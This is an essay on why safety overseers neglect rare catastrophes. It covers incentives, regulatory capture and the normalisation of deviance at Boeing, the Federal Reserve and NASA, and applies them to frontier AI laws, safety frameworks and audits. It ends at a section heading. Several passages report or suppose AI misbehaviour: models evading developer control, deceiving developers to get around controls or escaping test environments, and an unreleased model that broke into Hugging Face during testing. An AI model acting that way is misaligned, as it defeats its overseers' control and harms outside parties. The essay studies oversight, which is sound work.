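# Why Safety Overseers Neglect Rare Catastrophes, and Whether AI's Overseers Do

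## Who oversees dangerous technology, and two ways they can fail

An overseer is anyone whose job is to judge or limit the danger of a technology, whether on a company's safety team, on a board committee, at an outside evaluator or in a government agency. Nuclear plants have safety engineers and government inspectors, banks have risk officers and supervisors, and aircraft makers answer to certification agencies. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence now have overseers too.

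Overseers of dangerous technology spend much of their time on common hazards, such as worn parts, small fires and software faults, and they learn from each one. They can't learn this way from disasters that have never happened. Overseers may mishandle the risk of such disasters without being dishonest, either by worrying too little or by worrying and not saying so. Researchers have studied both failures in nuclear power, spaceflight, aviation, finance and public health, and the same concern has reached AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists "organisational risks" as one of four sources of AI catastrophe, alongside malicious use, competitive racing and loss of control over AI systems. Its examples include companies that have a weak safety culture or suppress employees' concerns.

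### The layers of oversight

The overseers closest to a technology work for the company that makes it. They see the test results first and understand them best, but their salaries come from the company whose product they may have to hold back. The board of directors sits above them and can overrule the chief executive, but it mostly knows what management chooses to tell it. Outside evaluators have their own reputations to protect, though they often need the company's permission to examine its product. Governments can compel companies to comply where a law allows it, but they tend to be the last to learn things.

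Overseers further from the technology are generally more independent but know less about it. Some regulators try to narrow this knowledge gap. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Without such efforts, a failure by overseers close to the technology can cause those further away to fail too. If a company's safety team keeps a doubt to itself, the board won't hear it, and neither will an agency that relies on the company's filings.

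### What counts as a rare catastrophe

A rare catastrophe is a disaster so unlikely in any one year that most overseers never see one, but so large that it still matters. If an accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, an overseer who spends thirty years in the job has about a 3 percent chance of seeing it. Even if the true risk were ten times higher, roughly three in four such overseers would never see the accident during their careers. Yet if the accident would kill 10,000 people, the one-in-a-thousand risk amounts to an average of ten deaths a year, the same as a hazard that kills ten people every year and gets constant attention.

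California has written a size threshold into law. The statute, SB 53, concerns the most capable AI models, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

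- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This size threshold is fairly low. A single airliner crash can meet it, while Hendrycks and colleagues had much worse in mind, up to human extinction. The statute sets no figure for likelihood, so it doesn't define how rare a catastrophe must be. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up through many small events. Still, the definition gives overseers a common standard, and New York and Illinois have adopted it almost word for word.

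### Concern and voice

Under-concern means giving a rare catastrophe a lower probability or less weight than the available evidence supports. Organisational silence is a shared habit of not voicing concerns that members privately hold. Either failure can occur without the other, so the table separates them. In the table, "voice" means that overseers tell decision-makers what they actually think of the danger.

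| | Speaks | Does not speak |
|---|---|---|
| **Concern matches the evidence** | Engineers argue against a launch in cold weather, as some did the night before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. | An evaluator doubts that the tests could have caught a dangerous ability, and lets the meeting move on. |
| **Concern falls short of the evidence** | A bank's risk officer assures the board that house prices will never fall across the whole country at once. | A hospital planning group never asks what a pandemic would do to its supply of masks. |

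The risk officer in the lower left states a mistaken view openly, so a colleague with better data can object. The two cells on the right are harder to deal with because they look alike from outside. The minutes of both meetings contain no warning. They also need different remedies. An anonymous reporting line may help the evaluator, but not planners who see nothing to report. Silence can also cause under-concern in others, since a newcomer who hears no objections may reasonably conclude there are none.

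Neither failure is fraud, in which an overseer knows of a danger and deliberately deceives others about it. The law has long had ways of dealing with fraud. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption will often cover a sincere underestimate, and the prohibition doesn't apply to an employee who keeps a doubt private, because the employee has made no statement.

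A low estimate is not under-concern either, if the evidence supports it. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that its collisions might create something able to destroy the Earth. Physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs it, judged the risk to be very low because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. An estimate should be judged by whether it fits what people could have known at the time. This makes under-concern hard to prove, since neither a disaster nor a decade without one settles the question.

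### Oversight of frontier AI in December 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It regulates itself mainly through a safety framework, a published set of rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards. The company picks areas of danger, typically including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and describes a capability threshold for each, the level of ability at which a model would become seriously dangerous. It tests new models against these thresholds. If a model reaches one, the framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or filters on what users can get from it. The company then summarises the tests in a system card, which it publishes alongside the model.

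In this arrangement the developer sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results. A board can add a check, as OpenAI's did in 2024 when it set up a Safety and Security Committee with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. Such a committee still relies largely on the company's own evidence.

Outside evaluators could supply different evidence if they had access to it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer gives assessors non-public access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can substantially influence the timing, the scope and whether the findings are published. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own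 homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides and support conclusions mainly about one system, to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. They advocate auditing, and Brundage works for an organisation that promotes it, but readers can accept their description of auditors' access without accepting their proposal.

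Two government bodies also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models from the leading companies, often before release and by agreement with them. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, on the grounds that the companies are American.

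The institute's US counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, has changed its name more than once and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and the request raised concerns about the centre's independence.

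The security agencies provide a second channel of American oversight. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary, classified assessment of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains, models above a secret threshold count as "covered", and the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to them before their release to selected "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on either step. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

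### What the laws require

Three American states and the European Union have written some of this into law. The state laws share a template, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares them in detail. The laws cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish and follow a safety framework on ten set topics, including thresholds, safeguards, protection against theft of the model and risks from the company's internal use of it. They must also release a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they arrange another schedule.

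| Law | Start | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Independent audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
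| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | No annual audit, but the Commission can demand access and evaluate a model itself | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same four categories as California. Three require actual harm: death or injury from theft of the model, death or injury from loss of control over it, or damage from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Only the remaining category can cover a near miss, an event that could have become a disaster but did not. It applies when a model, outside a test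 designed to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer would not have to report a model that escaped its test environment by other means and hurt nobody.

The public will see little of what developers do report. The states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. They will instead publish anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

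Illinois went furthest of the three. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify its annual audit as the significant step beyond the other two laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the findings within 30 days of receiving them. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, so a company that sets itself undemanding thresholds could pass.

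State fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies they apply to. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest developer in the top category, and far less for the largest. New York's maximums were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut both by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In Europe, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million under the ceiling described in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

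The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can also order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. None of the three states' laws allows an agency to stop a release because it judges the model too dangerous. The AI Office may not use these powers often. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the "first tool of choice", with enforcement if talks are not enough. If a developer offers commitments during formal talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* likens this procedure to settlements in EU competition law.

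The US federal government may gain a similar power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft bill would also override state AI laws.

The laws address silence more directly than under-concern. California and Illinois protect employees who report serious dangers, and the EU, in its code of practice, asks developers to promote a healthy risk culture. Under-concern is harder to legislate against because the states let each company set its own danger thresholds.

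### Five views of the problem

People who study these failures disagree about how common they are and what causes them. Some think overseers neglect rare catastrophes because their pay, careers and budgets reward them for attending to other things. Some sociologists who study accidents argue that organisations gradually come to treat warnings as normal, because each breach of a standard that ends harmlessly makes the next easier to accept. Other observers believe insiders often see the danger but stay quiet, out of fear or because each wrongly assumes the others aren't worried. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technologies for long periods with very few serious accidents, maintain that a well-run organisation can prevent rare disasters. Sceptics think overseers already give these dangers at least as much weight as the evidence warrants.

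## The view that overseers respond to the wrong incentives

Some economists and political scientists explain the neglect of rare catastrophes by overseers' incentives. On this view, even a competent, honest and well-informed overseer may do little about a rare catastrophe. Precautions cost money and cause arguments now, while the disaster will probably strike after the overseer has moved on, if it ever does. Neglect is therefore rational for the overseer, even when it is bad for everyone else.

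### The arithmetic of a term in office

Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and the official in charge of preventing it serves for five years. The chance that all five years pass without the disaster is 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent, so that share of officials who do nothing will leave office with the same clean record as a colleague who took every precaution.

Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion and a precaution costing $200 million a year would prevent it. With a 1 percent annual chance of disaster, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, so society gains $800 million a year on average by paying for the precaution. The precaution would be worth the money even if it removed only a quarter of the risk.

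For the official, pressing for the precaution means a fight with industry, less money for other work and delays that superiors will notice. In return, the official avoids a 4.9 percent chance of disgrace. An official who cared only about their career would press for the precaution only if disgrace would be at least 20 times as bad as the trouble of pressing for it.

The official's punishment is also limited. A person can lose a job and a reputation only once, whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion. Limited liability similarly caps shareholders' losses at what they invested, so the owners of a company worth $20 billion have no financial reason to fear a $100 billion accident more than a $20 billion one. Rare catastrophes matter so much to society because of their size, but decision-makers mostly leave that size out of their calculations.

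Longer terms would have a limited effect, since even a thirty-year career would probably end before the disaster. Conscience and professional pride matter more than the arithmetic implies, and some overseers would be among the victims. The arithmetic also holds only if nothing but a disaster can expose neglect. If somebody checked every year whether the precaution was in place, an official who neglected it could face consequences much sooner. In a democracy, voters could in principle demand such checks.

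### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters hold presidents to account in this way. They combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of federal spending and of damage from storms, floods, fires and earthquakes. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning. They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings, to see whether the president's party did better when the government had spent more there in the previous three years.

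Disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per resident was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, and Healy and Malhotra estimated that each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

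Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105 percent fall in later disaster damage, about $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 within a single four-year election cycle. When they included later years, allowing for interest and wear on the defences, they estimated a return of about $15 per dollar. These figures are averages over the projects that the government chose to fund. If it had funded the most urgent ones first, an additional dollar would have saved less than the average.

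The pattern fits the incentive view, but Healy and Malhotra's tests of why voters behave this way fit it less well. Short-sighted voters should respond more strongly to spending just before an election, but these voters didn't. They also gave no credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals. Relief spending on collective goods such as debris removal brought the president's party no detectable gain. Voters seem to have favoured relief because it paid them and their neighbours, rather than because they ignored the future.

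Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters are indifferent to prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities wanted the government to spend more on prevention even when this meant trade-offs, preferred prevention to relief, and favoured candidates who pursued it. Survey answers don't commit respondents to anything, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures. They suggest that voters rarely hear about preparedness because, unlike relief, it doesn't follow a newsworthy event.

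Officials may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after disasters than about preparing for them. If that is right, the incentive to favour relief is weaker than officials think, and better publicity for preparedness might change their behaviour. Publicity would not help much with a danger that never appears on a ballot and that few voters could assess.

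### Delegated certification at Boeing

Overseers also depend on the industries they regulate for information, expertise and sometimes their next job. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, through interest, dependence or shared outlook. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), applies the term to any process by which special interests affect state intervention. But *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more narrowly, requiring that the policy go against the public interest and that industry influence produced it. The stricter definition is more useful here, because regulators of complex technology can't do without the industry's knowledge.

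The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners, but it lets the manufacturer's employees do part of the work. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing staff acting as FAA representatives carried out much of the safety analysis for the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing was under pressure from a new Airbus model, the A320neo, so it put larger engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was quicker and spared airlines the cost of simulator training for their pilots.

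The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development Boeing gave MCAS more authority over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing argued to regulators that the system's record in a military tanker was enough evidence, although the version in the MAX differed in important ways.

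The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). The FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to the flaw. That December, an FAA risk analysis estimated that without a fix, the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

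The House Transportation Committee titled its account of the risk analysis "Gambling with the Public's Safety". Its final report, prepared by the Democratic majority's staff, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Transportation Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan" (Airline Weekly, *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*).

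The investigation found that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA, so the agency may have made some of its mistakes because it lacked that information. But the investigation also found that FAA managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns, and ignorance doesn't explain that. Self-interest might, though Barkett and colleagues prefer the explanation that decades of mostly successful collaboration had led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of checking its work. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive was at work, because an official protecting a career and one who trusts an old partner would both approve the certificate.

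### The burden of proof at the Federal Reserve

Pressure on overseers can also come from their own superiors. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. That April, the Federal Reserve (2023) announced the results of a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had done too little to make it correct the weaknesses they did identify.

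Part of the explanation was whether the burden of proof fell on those who said a bank was safe or those who said it wasn't. Supervisors told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to lighten the load on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a critical conclusion. They had no written instruction to do so, but had picked up the new expectations from internal discussions and from how others behaved.

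A higher burden of proof makes warnings take more work. An examiner who flags a problem has to collect evidence and defend the finding, and can avoid that work by letting the problem pass. The effect should be worst for rare disasters, since conclusive evidence of the danger may not exist until the disaster happens.

The review is weaker evidence than it might appear. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on the bank regulation blog bankregblog, describes the review's conclusions about the change in supervision as the most interesting but also the vaguest. The review partly blamed a 2018 loosening of the rules for mid-sized banks. *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, published by the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, instead blames inflation and the Fed's own tightening of financial conditions. Barr also had incentives of his own, since he took office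 in 2022, after the changes that the review criticised, and blaming the interest-rate rises would have meant blaming colleagues who were still in charge.

### AI developers that judge their own tests

Frontier AI developers mostly set and mark their own tests, and may lose months of revenue if a model fails one. Barkett and colleagues see this as the same self-certification that Congress criticised at Boeing. But Boeing's employees at least worked to standards that the government had set.

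OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who decides on safeguards in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or their appointee can accept or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Outsiders test a model's capabilities only if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

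The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what the framework obliges OpenAI to do. They graded its provisions by whether each one allows, encourages, requests or demands an action, where only a demand can't be avoided. By their reading, the framework requests tests for a small minority of the risks in a catalogue compiled by MIT researchers, and demands no tests. It also allows the chief executive to bypass the advisory group.

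The main finding of Coggins and colleagues depends partly on their method. They argue that the framework is materially "nothing more than a PDF file", but by that standard no voluntary policy could guarantee anything. They also conclude that the framework encourages the release of models with "medium" dangerous capabilities, but they infer this mainly from OpenAI's decision to drop that label. Citing a May 2024 announcement, they say that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board's safety committee, but he left it that September. Their point about discretion still holds, because the framework's text plainly gives management the decision and leaves the board to intervene afterwards.

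The law has also changed since they wrote. Under California's SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet such requirements.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits the incentive view only in part. In August it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. The company has since made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20 percent more computing, so the spending came after the event, as it does with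 disaster relief.

But a company that cared only about its next release would probably have done less. OpenAI paused training for about two weeks. In September, its *Path to Astra* declared that the new Astra model had reached "Critical", the framework's highest danger level, for cyberattacks, which obliged the company to add stronger safeguards. In November, it brought in four outside groups to assess its models and safeguards, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. These steps also had commercial benefits. A "Critical" rating shows customers that a model is powerful, and a company may prefer inviting assessors to having a government send them.

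### AI companies' influence over the rules

Companies may also shape the rules that outside overseers apply. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks. They did not approach anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table lists the channels of influence that the experts mentioned most often.

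| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies shape which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby and take part in formal policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who then advise policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies control what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers defer to prestigious companies and people | 7 |
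| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage, which then affects policy | 7 |

Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence companies had. Their main fear was weak regulation or none at all. The economic theory of capture, which goes back to George Stigler in 1971, emphasised the opposite danger, that established companies would welcome strict rules to keep out competitors.

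The interviews took place before any of the state laws on frontier AI had passed, and later work has been harsher. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat to the rule of law. Its examples include former policymakers who joined AI companies, large political donations and public officials who own shares in companies they regulate, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. These examples are good evidence of influence, but under Wei and colleagues' definition they don't establish capture unless the resulting policy also harms the public. New York's 90 percent cut in its maximum fines, for instance, would count as capture only if companies brought it about and it made people less safe.

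*Law Proofing the Future* shares this worry about capture, but warns that lawmakers who hurry to regulate AI may cause it themselves, because they turn to the dominant companies for the expertise they know they lack. The problem would be worst for rare catastrophes, because there are no past accidents to study and almost all the evidence comes from inside the companies.

### Rare disasters or laxity in general

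The incentive view predicts that overseers will neglect rare disasters in particular. The 1 percent disaster and a hazard with a 50 percent chance of causing $2 billion of damage each year both cost society $1 billion a year on average. But the chance of at least one occurrence during a five-year term is about 97 percent (1 − 0.5⁵) for the frequent hazard and 4.9 percent for the rare one. An official who cared only about blame would work hard to prevent the frequent hazard and largely ignore the rare one, even though society should be willing to pay as much to prevent either.

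The evidence doesn't show this contrast. Natural disasters are common in most American counties. In 95 percent of Healy and Malhotra's observations, each covering one county in one election, at least one event in the previous three years had caused $50,000 or more in damage. Voters didn't reward preparedness even for these familiar hazards. Falling bond prices and nervous depositors are also familiar to bankers, and the Fed called Silicon Valley Bank's failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*).

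The 737 MAX is even harder to explain by incentives. By December 2018 the FAA was no longer dealing with a rare disaster. Fifteen crashes over a few decades would mean one every two or three years, though the rate would have been lower at first, when airlines had few of the aircraft in service. Officials who kept the MAX flying took a substantial risk that another would crash while they were still in their jobs, so even an official who cared only about avoiding blame had good reason to ground it.

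Defenders of the incentive view can reply that regulators feared the immediate anger over grounding a new airliner more than they feared later blame. That may be true, but it makes the view harder to test. Incentives can also make regulators too cautious, as critics of drug approval have long argued, so defenders have to specify in advance which kind of blame will matter more. A better test would compare how much the same overseers spend on hazards that cause the same average harm but strike with different frequency. Another would compare agencies whose heads serve short terms with agencies whose heads serve long ones. Neither the voting studies nor the case histories make such a comparison. They give good reason to think that incentives weaken oversight in general, but much less reason to think that incentives explain why rare catastrophes in particular get so little attention.

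The view also has trouble explaining why overseers would stay silent about a danger. A purely self-interested overseer could easily avoid blame by filing a written warning and then going along with the decision. If the disaster happened, the memo would be evidence that somebody else was to blame. Organisations full of such people should have plenty of written warnings about rare catastrophes and not much action on them. Where the files contain no warnings, either writing one has more drawbacks for an overseer than it seems to, or the overseer never saw the danger.

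## The view that organisations come to treat warnings as normal

Some sociologists think the usual problem before a disaster is that overseers don't see the danger, and so can't warn of it, even when evidence of it has reached them many times. Each time a warning proves harmless, the people who handle it grow more used to it, until they stop regarding it as a warning. On this view, the people who approve a fatal decision are mostly competent and sincere, and believe they are following the rules.

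### From incubation to drift

The idea goes back to the British sociologist Barry Turner. According to Leadership Reverie (2022), a blog on leadership, he reviewed 84 British accident reports covering ten years and concluded that accidents in large technological systems almost never happen by chance. The conditions for them build up beforehand, sometimes for years, in what he called an incubation period. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), Turner examined the public inquiries into three disasters and found that the institutions involved had held rigid beliefs, let other problems distract them and neglected complaints from outsiders. One of the disasters was at Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school in 1966 after local people had complained about it for years.

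Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who had studied the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, argued in 1984 that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sometimes have serious accidents however well people run them. He called these "normal accidents". The parts of a complex system can interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Turner thought people could prevent disasters by spotting the conditions in time, but Perrow doubted that anyone could spot every dangerous combination.

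In a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the American sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the people closest to a danger often fail to see it because they come to accept breaches of a safety standard when nothing bad follows. She called this process the normalisation of deviance. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, later described how such breaches add up. As Barkett and colleagues summarise his theory of drift, an organisation under competitive pressure moves towards the limit of safe operation in small steps, and each step makes the next easier to justify.

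Perrow's theory and Vaughan's explain different accidents. Perrow's normal accidents can come as a complete surprise, whereas Vaughan's normalisation requires a warning that people noticed and then explained away. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book, Allinson (1998) writes that Perrow did not regard Challenger as a normal accident.

### The amoral calculator

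Vaughan set her theory against what Robert Kagan and John Scholz had called the "amoral calculator", a manager who breaks a rule whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. The self-interested official of the incentive view is similar. The standard example of an amoral calculator is Ford's handling of the Pinto, a car with a dangerous design flaw. Ford's officials compared the cost of fixing the flaw with the cost of the expected deaths, valuing each life at $200,000, and did not change the design.

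Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, argues that researchers have often assumed that offenders weigh costs against benefits, but have seldom tested whether they do. She cites a study of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which contained evidence that anyone had weighed them carefully. This matters for prevention because a heavier fine may deter people who make that calculation, but people who believe they are complying with the rules don't expect to be fined. Vaughan still wants to hold individuals accountable, but she expects their replacements to make similar decisions under the same pressures.

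Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that she chose the Challenger accident as an example of misconduct because the presidential commission that investigated it had reported that managers broke NASA's rules. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's written procedures and found that the managers had followed them. She dropped her hypothesis of misconduct and spent years reconstructing every decision about the shuttle's boosters from 1977 onwards, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents.

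### How damage to the O-rings became acceptable

Each shuttle took off using two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments to keep hot gas from escaping. Each joint had a primary ring and a secondary one as a backup. NASA put the joint in its most serious category, for parts whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill the crew.

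Hot gas reached the rings and eroded them, which the designers hadn't expected. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers found erosion of the primary rings on 14 of the 24 missions before Challenger's last flight, including nine of the final ten. The engineers also found erosion on some secondary rings.

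NASA did not ignore the damage. Vaughan found that the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters went through the same sequence again and again:

1. They found damage after a flight and treated it as a sign of possible danger.
2. They officially recorded that the risk had increased.
3. They analysed the damage and ran tests.
4. They classified the damage as an acceptable risk.
5. The shuttle flew again.

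When the group first accepted erosion, it set a numerical limit on how much was tolerable. The next flight returned safely and became a precedent, and the group later raised the limit to allow worse damage. After enough repetitions, the group stopped treating erosion as a problem. A booster manager quoted by Sedlar and colleagues said afterwards that NASA had come to expect erosion, so it was "no longer considered an anomaly" that needed fixing before another launch.

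The early evidence was easy to misread. Everyone expected a new, reusable spacecraft to come back with some damage. When a joint was damaged, engineers traced the incident to a local cause and fixed it, and the joints came back undamaged on the next few flights. One fix involved a heat-resistant putty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. By the time erosion became frequent, the group had many analyses concluding that the joints could tolerate it.

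The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, thought these analyses rested on an error. NASA had claimed a "safety margin of three" for the rings. Feynman, whom Allinson quotes, compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety margin because its designers never meant the beam to crack. The erosion likewise showed that the engineers didn't understand the joint, so they had no good reason to expect the next erosion to stop at a third.

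NASA's official language also made the danger sound routine. Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA required engineers to classify every remaining risk before a launch. In 1985, after severe erosion on one mission, managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters and then waived it before every remaining flight that year. The commission took the waivers to mean that managers had ignored a safety rule, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that a problem had received an extra review. If Vaughan is right, the managers followed the rule, but the rule let them keep flying without fixing the joint.

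Money affected which problems got attention. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress routine, economical flights that satellite companies would help pay for. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank in the sea, whereas eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences". Supporters of the incentive view could also cite this remark, although the manager doesn't seem to have thought he was gambling with lives.

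### The night before the launch

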